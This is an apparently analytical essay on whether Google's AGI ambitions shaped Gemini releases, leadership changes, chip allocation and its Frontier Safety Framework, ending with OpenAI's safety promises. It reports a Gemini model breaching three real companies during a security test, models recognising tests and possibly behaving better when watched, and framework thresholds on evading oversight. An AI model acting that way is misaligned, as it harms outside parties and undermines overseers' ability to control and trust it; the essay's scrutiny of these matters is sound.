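Hassabis was more cautious, calling some of the excitement about AGI overblown because existing systems were too inconsistent to count as fully general. He said an ordinary person could find an obvious flaw in one within minutes, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in a real AGI. He also set a demanding standard for AGI, citing Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. When the interviewer asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, Brin answered "Before" and joked that Hassabis, who answered "Just after", was sandbagging.

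In the remarks VentureBeat quotes, neither man objects to trying to be first, though the article presents the exchange as a clash between speed and restraint. Hassabis disagreed with Brin about what AGI is and how soon it will come. Their timelines differed by perhaps a year or two, which would not have changed Google's roadmap much, and they agreed on the general method. Hassabis said that Google should push existing techniques as far as they would go and also work hard on ideas that might be ready in six months or a year (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). Brin agreed that Google needed both, though he guessed that better algorithms would matter more than more chips.

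### Gemini 3.5 Pro

The approach seemed to be working by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Even then, Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that nobody yet had a recipe for AGI and that it still required research, according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*.

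Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was delayed. Google presented it in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but it was weaker than the company wanted at writing, understanding and fixing software. In late June, Google added more programming examples to the model's training data, but this helped less than expected, and Google went back to training, according to a Bloomberg report that Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* summarizes.

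Rumors then pointed to a release on July 17. On July 16, Bloomberg reported a further delay, possibly of months, and Alphabet's shares fell by about 4%. 华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱* also blames bureaucracy, a shortage of compute and the loss of staff. Google replied that it was testing 3.5 Pro and other models with partners and "shipping quickly across a wide range of models".

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model had missed three deadlines by August. In the meantime, Google had released only smaller, faster models from its Flash series. The strongest of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and one or two Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index.

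On August 10, a Google spokesperson still said 3.5 Pro was in testing. The next day, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis believed Google might have shelved the model and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. On Alphabet's latest earnings call, Pichai had told investors he was confident Gemini would stay in the lead, although SemiAnalysis ranked Google eighth among AI developers at the time. Google's next large release was Gemini 4 Argon.

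Google delayed 3.5 Pro for months, which hurt its reputation and share price. The reports attribute the delay to poor coding performance, and Google did not claim in its own statements that the model was too dangerous to release, so the delay does not show that Google puts safety first.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that 3.5 Pro was late because Google had not made coding a priority. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were getting ahead in coding and in agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said. A company notices such a mistake only after several months, and then it has to catch up.

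If this is right, Google was concentrating on its existing business within months of Brin's announcement that Gemini would be the very first AGI. That counts against the view that the pursuit of AGI determined the roadmap, because a model that writes good software can also help to build the next model. Pichai now cites this ability as a reason for being at the frontier.

The engineers spoke anonymously, and only one of them described the choice of search and chat over coding. By then, they all knew how important coding had become. A company fully committed to AGI in 2025 could still have thought another ability mattered more. In a post quoted by Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Dan Shipper, who runs the AI company Every, wrote that Hassabis considers other research directions more important to his long-term goal, even if they help less with competition today. One example is world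 models, which simulate how the physical world behaves.

Google has conceded part of the engineers' account. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents and was working on it. In an interview in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, Kavukcuoglu said Google had learned a lot about coding since Gemini 3. He admitted that "we were sort of walking around" the change from a model to an agent before tackling it directly.

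### The August 2026 reorganization

Google announced a change in the leadership of its AI work on August 5, 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still heads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, so Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and Google's platforms for AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

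Jeff Dean left the same day, after 27 years at Google. He and three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Gemini co-leader Oriol Vinyals, founded a company to automate scientific research. Google said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job were unconnected. Noam Shazeer, another Gemini co-leader, had gone to OpenAI in June, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had joined Anthropic the same week. Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's leaders still at Google, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*.

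All three men who wrote to staff about the change mentioned AGI. Hassabis felt it was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what came next. In February he had said it was still five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Five years may well seem close to someone who has worked on AGI all his life, but he sounds more urgent in August. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier".

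Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu's message, in which he said the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" had not changed. His main concern was to clear the way for Google's "ambitious Gemini roadmap" while the laboratory moved toward AGI, and he wanted the laboratory to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Pichai and Kavukcuoglu both asked for more speed, but neither explained in these passages how Google would keep that from reducing its safety work.

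Google and Hassabis say that he chose to step back to concentrate on science and long-term strategy, and The Next Web notes that he had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for about a year. Some people close to DeepMind suspect a quarrel at the top, which The Next Web calls informed speculation. One engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is doing badly, the usual response is "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities".

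Hassabis had spent longer trying to build AGI than almost anyone. If Google replaced him because Gemini was behind, the change more obviously served the race with OpenAI and Anthropic than his long-term research. But a company that wants to reach AGI first needs competitive models, and Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind since 2012 rather than being hired from outside to sell products. Hassabis's new role also left a senior leader free to think about AGI. In September Google DeepMind started an institute to debate what should follow AGI, including its safety and how to share the economic gains (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

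Engineers described other problems to Nolan. Some were upset that the laboratory was losing its independence from the rest of Google and that power was moving from London to California. Others were exhausted. One, who had been working 60-hour weeks, the number in Brin's memo, said "it is a race" and that people felt they had to catch up. Brin had warned that longer hours could cause burnout, but this engineer said people burned out at 60. Google also lost staff over its April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, which it made after dropping a pledge about weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the agreement in June.

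Google disputed much of this. It denied that power was moving to California and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership, research autonomy and London office. It also said that people regularly move between technology companies and that other researchers had said publicly how much they liked their work. A company with a serious morale problem might say the same, but the critics are three current engineers and one former employee, who may not be typical of the laboratory.

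### Gemini 4 Argon and the November interview

Google released Argon in the autumn, at first with restricted access. Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Pichai in October, wrote that Argon beat the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic in tests of coding, mathematics, science and office work. Pichai said Google had taken longer than usual over Argon to test it.

Kantrowitz asked Pichai why Google needed the best model when cheaper ones were good enough for Maps, Gmail and Search. Pichai replied that this was "definitely not how I have thought about it at all". Kantrowitz also records more specific reasons for wanting the best model. A company at the frontier sees new abilities earlier and can prepare for them, and some cloud customers want the strongest model. Frontier models are also better at helping to develop their successors, which matters more as AI does more of the work of building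 AI, a process engineers call recursive self-improvement. Pichai said that Google was still "pretty far from the end state", and that agents were helping human researchers with parts of the work.

Self-improvement is the strongest argument for being first. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow, whereas the leads Epoch AI counted lasted a median of about seven weeks. But the argument doesn't depend on wanting AGI, because a company that only wanted to sell the best chatbot would value a growing lead just as much.

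Google released three more Gemini 4 models, called Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. By the end of November, when the Financial Times published its interview with Kavukcuoglu, they were competing with Anthropic's models for first place in the rankings.

In the interview, he stated Google's aims more firmly than Pichai had. He called the frontier "priority zero" and AGI the company's fixed compass, and said he was 100% certain that Google would set the standard at the frontier. According to Mint, he acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition. Google therefore cannot specify its goal exactly.

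Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases to self-improvement, the same process that worries many safety researchers. He said Google would not completely give up human oversight of this process, because it might lose control of a superintelligent system. This is a real but loose limit, since Google could hand nearly all of the work to AI and still say that people were overseeing it. He also did not say how much Google would slow down to keep people involved.

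SemiAnalysis had written in August that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. Gemini researchers pinned the report to their desks as motivation and, once Google was back on top, demanded that SemiAnalysis withdraw it. Kavukcuoglu responded that he enjoyed some friendly teasing, but Google hadn't become good overnight. He said it had chosen its investments six or seven months earlier, and the bets had paid off one after another. Some researchers had left, but he called such moves very common in AI and said that Google's strategy and focus had not changed.

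Google made those bets six or seven months before the interview, in late April or May 2026. Kavukcuoglu did not take charge of the laboratory until August, so the reorganization cannot be the reason for them. Google was also already training Gemini 4 when he took over. He may still deserve much of the credit, because he had been overseeing Gemini in his earlier job. The bets also came before 3.5 Pro missed its June date, so they were not a response to that delay.

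In September, Kavukcuoglu said that many of the ideas in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back "like a year or more". This fits his account in November if Google researched the ideas in 2025 and chose in the spring of 2026 which ones to back. Either way, Brin's memo came first, so the goal of AGI could have influenced the choice. But the weakness in coding was also known by then and could have influenced it just as easily.

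### Money and chips

Google's plan depends on a huge amount of hardware. In July 2026, Alphabet raised its forecast for the year's capital spending from $190 billion to as much as $205 billion. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. In October, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors expressed doubts about the spending, according to Morris.

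The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's investment as a bet on self-improving AI. He admitted that today's revenue could not justify it and warned of a possible "air pocket". This is evidence that some of Google's strategists are looking well beyond current products. But Sekhon was describing the whole industry, and companies often invest ahead of revenue because they expect to sell more later.

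Google divides its chips between developing its own AI and its cloud business, which rents them to other companies at a high markup. Using a chip to train Gemini therefore means giving up rental income. "Our cloud business is at any given moment in time forgoing short-term revenues," Pichai told Kantrowitz, because Google was using the compute to develop frontier AI.

Google was also short of chips for its own customers. Pichai said people used almost 25 trillion tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, in Argon's first 72 hours. That is roughly 95 million a second and about three times as many as Gemini 3 handled in the same period. Google could not serve everyone who wanted to use the model, but it kept reserving chips for research.

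Pichai's remark is the best evidence that Google gives something up to stay at the frontier, but it would be stronger if he had given an amount. He was also answering critics who thought Google had settled for cheaper models, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. The lost revenue is also only "short-term", so Google may lose some rent this year and earn more next year from a better Gemini.

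As Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu helps settle disputes over the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, and can coordinate with the chip design, cloud and main product teams. He kept that job when he took over the laboratory, so he now helps decide how many chips his own laboratory gets. This probably makes it easier for Google to favor frontier research over its other businesses, although Pichai can overrule him.

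Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that competition for chips inside Google was not zero-sum, because research and products feed each other. This is plausible over several years, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but not on any given day, when the number of chips is fixed.

### AGI or catching up

The table applies the three conditions from the first section to Google's main decisions.

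| Decision | AGI goal came before it | What Google gave up | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Yes | DeepMind's independence and a separate frontier project | ChatGPT's success and a shortage of chips |
| Putting search and chat before coding, 2025 | Yes | Progress in coding | Defending the search business |
| Choosing the bets behind Gemini 4, spring 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Rivals' lead in coding |
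| Replacing Hassabis, August 2026 | Yes | Its best-known AI scientist as head of the laboratory | Late models, or his own wishes |
| Keeping chips from cloud customers, 2026 | Yes | Some cloud revenue | Future sales of better models |

DeepMind has had the goal since 2010, so every decision meets the condition about timing. That includes the choice of search and chat over coding, which may well have slowed Google's progress toward AGI. Because the goal was there throughout, it cannot by itself explain why Google acted differently from one year to the next.

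The progress of Google's rivals explains the changes better. After ChatGPT came out, Google merged its laboratories and Brin came back. Coding became a "big focus" inside the laboratory once Google was behind in it, and 3.5 Pro was months late when Pichai called for acceleration in August 2026. Google worked on what its competitors already did well, as companies that are catching up tend to do.

Catching up is a less convincing explanation for how much Google spends on the frontier. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic have to win on models to survive, whereas Google "could end up doing very well in the AI race overall" without being at the frontier. Google has the customers, the cloud business and the chips, and could have put decent models into its products and rented out the rest of its hardware. Pichai rejected that plan even though it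 would have brought in more money at first.

The goal of AGI is one possible reason for this choice, and fear for the search business is another. If chatbots replace search, a decent model might not be enough to keep Google's users. Hassabis described the problem to Lichtenberg by saying, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

World models are a better test because Google is under less pressure to match OpenAI in them, since OpenAI has concentrated more on language models. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google wants to be at the frontier of every possible approach, partly to "develop a much better AGI model". This comes fairly close to Larkfield's research project with no foreseeable product, although Pichai also expects world models to be useful in robotics. If Shipper is right that Google had to shift from such research to coding in order to compete, world models should have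 lost chips and staff after August 2026. If they kept a steady share of both while 3.5 Pro was failing and cloud customers were waiting for capacity, that would be much stronger evidence that AGI is Google's goal than anything Brin or Kavukcuoglu has said.

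## Google's safety commitments and the release of Gemini models

Google's model releases help in judging how much it cares about safety, because they show whether its safety rules changed a release date, limited who could use a model, or only produced a document. The way Google divides its chips is little help here, though it may show how much the company wants AGI.

### Thresholds and who decides

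Google DeepMind introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Version 3.1 (April 17, 2026) uses two kinds of threshold. A model that reaches a critical capability level could, without safeguards, create a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked capability levels are lower and cover possible harm that is significant but not severe.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
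|---|---|---|
| Weapons (tracked) | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a significant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | None specified |
| Weapons (critical) | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks (critical) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
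| Manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result | Level 2+ |
| Stealth (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | None specified |
| Faster AI research (critical) | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | Level 3 |
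| Automated AI research (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels describe how well a company protects a model against theft. They follow a scale from the research institute RAND, except for level 2+, which Google added to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. It also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, in case a model improves between rounds of tests. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan may simply be to move the alert threshold, if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level.

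A model that reaches none of the levels is acceptable for release. If a model reaches one, Google adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse, and then estimates the remaining risk. For a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk.

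Google does not identify this governance function, and no one outside the company can veto a release. The framework's single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating hard cases, so readers can't tell whether the people who judge the risk are also responsible for the launch date.

The rules restrict release more than development. After a model reaches a critical level, Google may keep training it before the safeguards for release are in place, if it considers the model secure enough against theft. It may also give a model to a small number of trusted testers without the full assessment if the governance function considers the risk acceptable. A company with these rules could reach AGI first without releasing it.

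### How rivals' safeguards affect Google's

Under the framework, Google may consider what other companies' public models can do, and how well those companies protect them, when it estimates the remaining risk of misuse. If similar models have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

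This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who already has an unprotected model gains little from another one. But suppose Larkfield's rival releases a poorly protected model that raises the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack from 2% to 5%. A similar model from Larkfield would raise it only to 5.2%, so Larkfield decides it can release one with weak safeguards too. Together, the two models add 3.2 percentage points. Yet if either company withdrew its model, the chance would fall by only about 0.2 points, so each could truthfully claim that its own model makes almost no difference.

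The clause is most useful to a company that is catching up, since the first company to reach a dangerous ability has no similar model to point to. This gives some support to the argument for a careful leader, because followers couldn't use a leader with strong safeguards as an excuse for weak ones. However, a single careless developer at the same level would give them that excuse.

Google does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for releasing models that could automate AI research or escape control. That makes sense, because another company's uncontrollable model does not make Google's any easier to control. Fully automated AI research is the threshold most closely connected with a race to AGI. For models that reach it, Google recommends its strongest security measures, but it emphasizes that the whole frontier AI field must adopt them and does not promise to do so alone.

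### What changed between versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. An update in February 2025 added recommended security levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). AINews reported that version 3.0, released in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. That version also sharpened the definitions of the framework's critical levels to single out the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025).

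Version 3.1 added the tracked levels, combined misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) with AI research in one risk area, and raised the recommended security for weapons, cyber and manipulation to level 2+. It was the only version that Google published without a press release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the update an improvement overall but describes the governance section as thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgment.

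So Google has mostly extended the framework, while leaving itself free to decide when a model is safe enough.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late document

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming".

The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development. Google had called the March model "experimental" and now offered a "preview" that was essentially the same. The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testing. On April 28, Google added that outside testers had taken part, but it did not name them.

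In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking a promise made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. AI companies had agreed there to report publicly on their models' abilities and to explain what part outsiders, such as government safety institutes, had in testing them. The legislators called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025). In an accompanying statement quoted by TIME, Lord Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated such commitments as optional.

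Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent "rigorous safety checks" by outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But Google said it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 only after releasing the model.

Google may have technically kept its promise to report on the model's abilities, because the promise set no deadline. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating the spirit of the promise. The institute's late access is the more serious problem, because tests that begin after a release can't delay it. Google has since disclosed that 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so the card was missing for a model with at least one worrying result.

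Nothing here suggests that safety concerns changed the release date or who could use the model. Google released it a month after Brin's memo about the "final race to AGI", which is consistent with Google being in a hurry but does not prove it.

### Gemini 3 Pro: a better document

Google published much more about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) assessed risks from the model involving weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, and concluded that the model had reached no critical level.

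Experts tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could help with weapons by trying to get it to assist with each stage of an attack and comparing its answers with what a person could find online. They found that it mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it might save time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. In a separate assessment, outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four grades.

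The model came closest to a critical level in cybersecurity. It crossed the alert threshold there by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set, though it solved none of 13 from a newer set from start to finish. It was well below the alert threshold for AI research. It passed one of four stealth tests and three of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation.

The outside groups tested an earlier version of the model. Google said, based on its own tests, that the final version was not materially more capable.

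The results on weapons are harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a test of planning gene cloning. Between the two assessments, Google had revised the framework to measure expected real-world harm as well as ability.

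The revision may have been a sensible correction, since further analysis of Deep Think had found that it was below the critical level. But it means a more capable model can trigger fewer warnings than its predecessor, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the new threshold. Google still kept its weapons-related safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro.

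Google had clearly improved its reporting since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nothing in the published results suggests that Google also changed the release, and the framework did not require a change because the model had not reached any critical level.

### The May 2026 test

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three outside companies during a security test run by the firm Irregular. Irregular told Google about it at the end of July, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google confirmed it publicly on September 18, about seven weeks later. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by then Google was one of the only AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse.

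Google argued that it did not have to tell the public about the incident because the model's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. It also said the incident had caused no damage and was not a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The model was right to stop, but until Google disclosed the incident, outsiders could not examine the claim that it had stopped.

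Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the hacks. She said Google had also worked with the testing firm, Irregular, on changes to its procedures. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems and added safeguards. These changes affect how Google and Irregular test models, not when Google releases them.

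### Gemini 4 Argon: restricted access

Google announced Argon twelve days later, on September 30. It gave the model first to trusted security specialists in its Fairwind program, who look for software flaws to fix. Google planned to release it next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan, then to everyone else. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google restricted access because of the model's cyber abilities and was also taking part in the American government's voluntary process for seeing models before release.

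The specialists and Google's own security teams were to get Argon without its cyber guardrails, the safeguards that block dangerous requests. In Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google names four areas in which it wanted stronger protection before a wide release:

- misuse by customers
- prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or website take over the model
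- monitoring for misalignment
- the closed environments in which the model runs

The last item may owe something to the May test, though Google's rivals had had similar accidents.

On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone, ending a 13-day restriction. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's safety work the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, so this time the public did not have to wait three weeks for an account of it.

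Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, attempts to break the safeguards, and checks on whether the model recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms on them. It also assesses the risk that Google could lose control of its models. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the report is 217 pages long, plus 14 for the model card.

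The results were more worrying than those for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth. Google added new safeguards in response.

Thezvi found Argon relatively well behaved in everyday use and thought the major laboratories' practical decisions had been reasonable so far. But he complained that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He also noted that Argon recognizes tests much more often than its predecessors did. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, though he saw evidence both for and against this effect.

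Google's report also found no significant overall speed-up of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Yet in November Kavukcuoglu attributed Google's faster releases to self-improvement. Both claims could be true, since more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. But if self-improvement has made AI progress substantially faster, Google has reached one of its own critical levels and should be protecting its models at security level 3.

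Pichai told Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that Google took longer than usual over Argon "given its capabilities", though he did not say in that answer how much longer. The extra time is notable because each further week made Google look slower. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) describes Argon as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI after Google had abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro.

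The 13 days are still hard to interpret, because Google gave no public release date when it announced the model. Perhaps Google would have released Argon to everyone on September 30 if the model had been less dangerous. Or perhaps Google had planned a mid-October release and announced the model early to show that it was back at the frontier. In that case, it gave up nothing by waiting. Google was also short of chips to serve the model, another reason to add customers gradually.

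The form of access is better evidence of safety's influence. Security specialists got a version of Argon without cyber guardrails and the public did not, which a chip shortage does not explain. The American government's process may have added to the pressure for caution, but it was voluntary. Safety therefore changed who could use Argon's full abilities, and probably changed the release date by an unknown amount.

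Britain's AI Security Institute also got access before the general release this time. On October 12, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of Argon and other models, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Google released Argon to everyone the next day. The institute's findings can't have had much influence on the release date unless it had already reported the main ones.

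### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

Google's AI Principles of 2018 ruled out using AI to develop weapons or surveillance tools. Google removed this pledge in February 2025, the same month it published version 2.0 of the framework.

Hassabis co-wrote a post that gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason for dropping the promise, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis may have meant competition between countries as much as between companies. By contrast, Google did not openly cite competition as a reason for publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late.

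Google's April 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who said on X that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation.

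Google also promised to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safeguards in a similar agreement.

A Google spokesperson said the contract extended an existing one and that the company still agreed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. In an internal newsletter, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, endorsed "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same terms, so Google was again justifying its standards partly by what other developers did.

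Money was probably not the main reason. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that such agreements were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.1% of what Alphabet expected to invest in 2026. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government declared it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* suggests that Google wanted to avoid the same treatment. If so, Google was protecting its position with the government, which a company might do whether or not it was trying to build AGI.

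More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject classified work, arguing that Google would have no way of knowing how the military used its models. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the contract, and that he could not stay "in good conscience" after it did. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, left over the contract the same month.

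The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned next, in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Kirsch said Google's oversight was not good enough for safe military use in classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI Principles, and that employees can raise concerns without retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

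The employees' objection also applies to the Frontier Safety Framework. Google relies on monitoring after a release to notice misuse and correct its safety cases. If Google can't see what happens on classified networks, it can't notice misuse there or use what happens there to correct its safety cases, even if it tested the model carefully before release.

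## OpenAI's promises about rivals, compute and testing time

Google's safety framework mostly commits the company to a procedure. OpenAI has made more specific promises, so it is easier to check what happened to them. It promised to help a careful rival that was about to reach AGI first, and later to reserve a fifth of its chips for safety research. Both promises would be hard for a company in a race to keep. OpenAI also promised to test its models before release, and it set out when it could weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones.

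### Helping a rival to finish first

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

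Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had argued inside OpenAI for such a clause, which he called "merge and assist". This comes from notes he took at the time, which The New Yorker obtained and Tech Brew summarizes. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, but as the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained the power to veto any such merger.

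Amodei now competes with OpenAI, and Tech Brew's account is second-hand, but he wrote the notes before Anthropic existed. If they are accurate, then within about a year of making its promise, OpenAI could no longer keep it without an investor's consent. I would give the veto more weight than the promise, because a contract is better evidence of what a company will do than a charter is.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause. That doesn't mean it has broken the promise, because OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough and how close they are to AGI. Its founders had feared that Hassabis could use AGI to create a dictatorship, so they were unlikely to stand aside for DeepMind. In the race model's terms, the clause applies to rivals toward whom OpenAI's enmity is already low, meaning it doesn't much mind if they succeed, and does nothing about the rivals it fears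 most.

Withdrawing would also help less in a crowded race. In the version of the model where nobody knows any team's capability, two bitter enemies with μ = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster, and if one drops out, the other can take every precaution. With five such teams, one withdrawal lowers the chance only from 80% to 75%. These figures don't include the help OpenAI would give the leader, which might put that team further ahead of the other three.

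Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI. If he is right, the promise has lapsed, because it applies only to a project that gets close to AGI "before we do".

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for anyone. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further". Such cooperation could matter a great deal, but the principles don't specify what would trigger it or require OpenAI to give up its own attempt to build AGI. The Charter, including the old promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, although insiders told The New Yorker that it no longer guides the company.

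### A fifth of the chips

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to the promised 20%. Six people familiar with its work told him that it got a far smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those making the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

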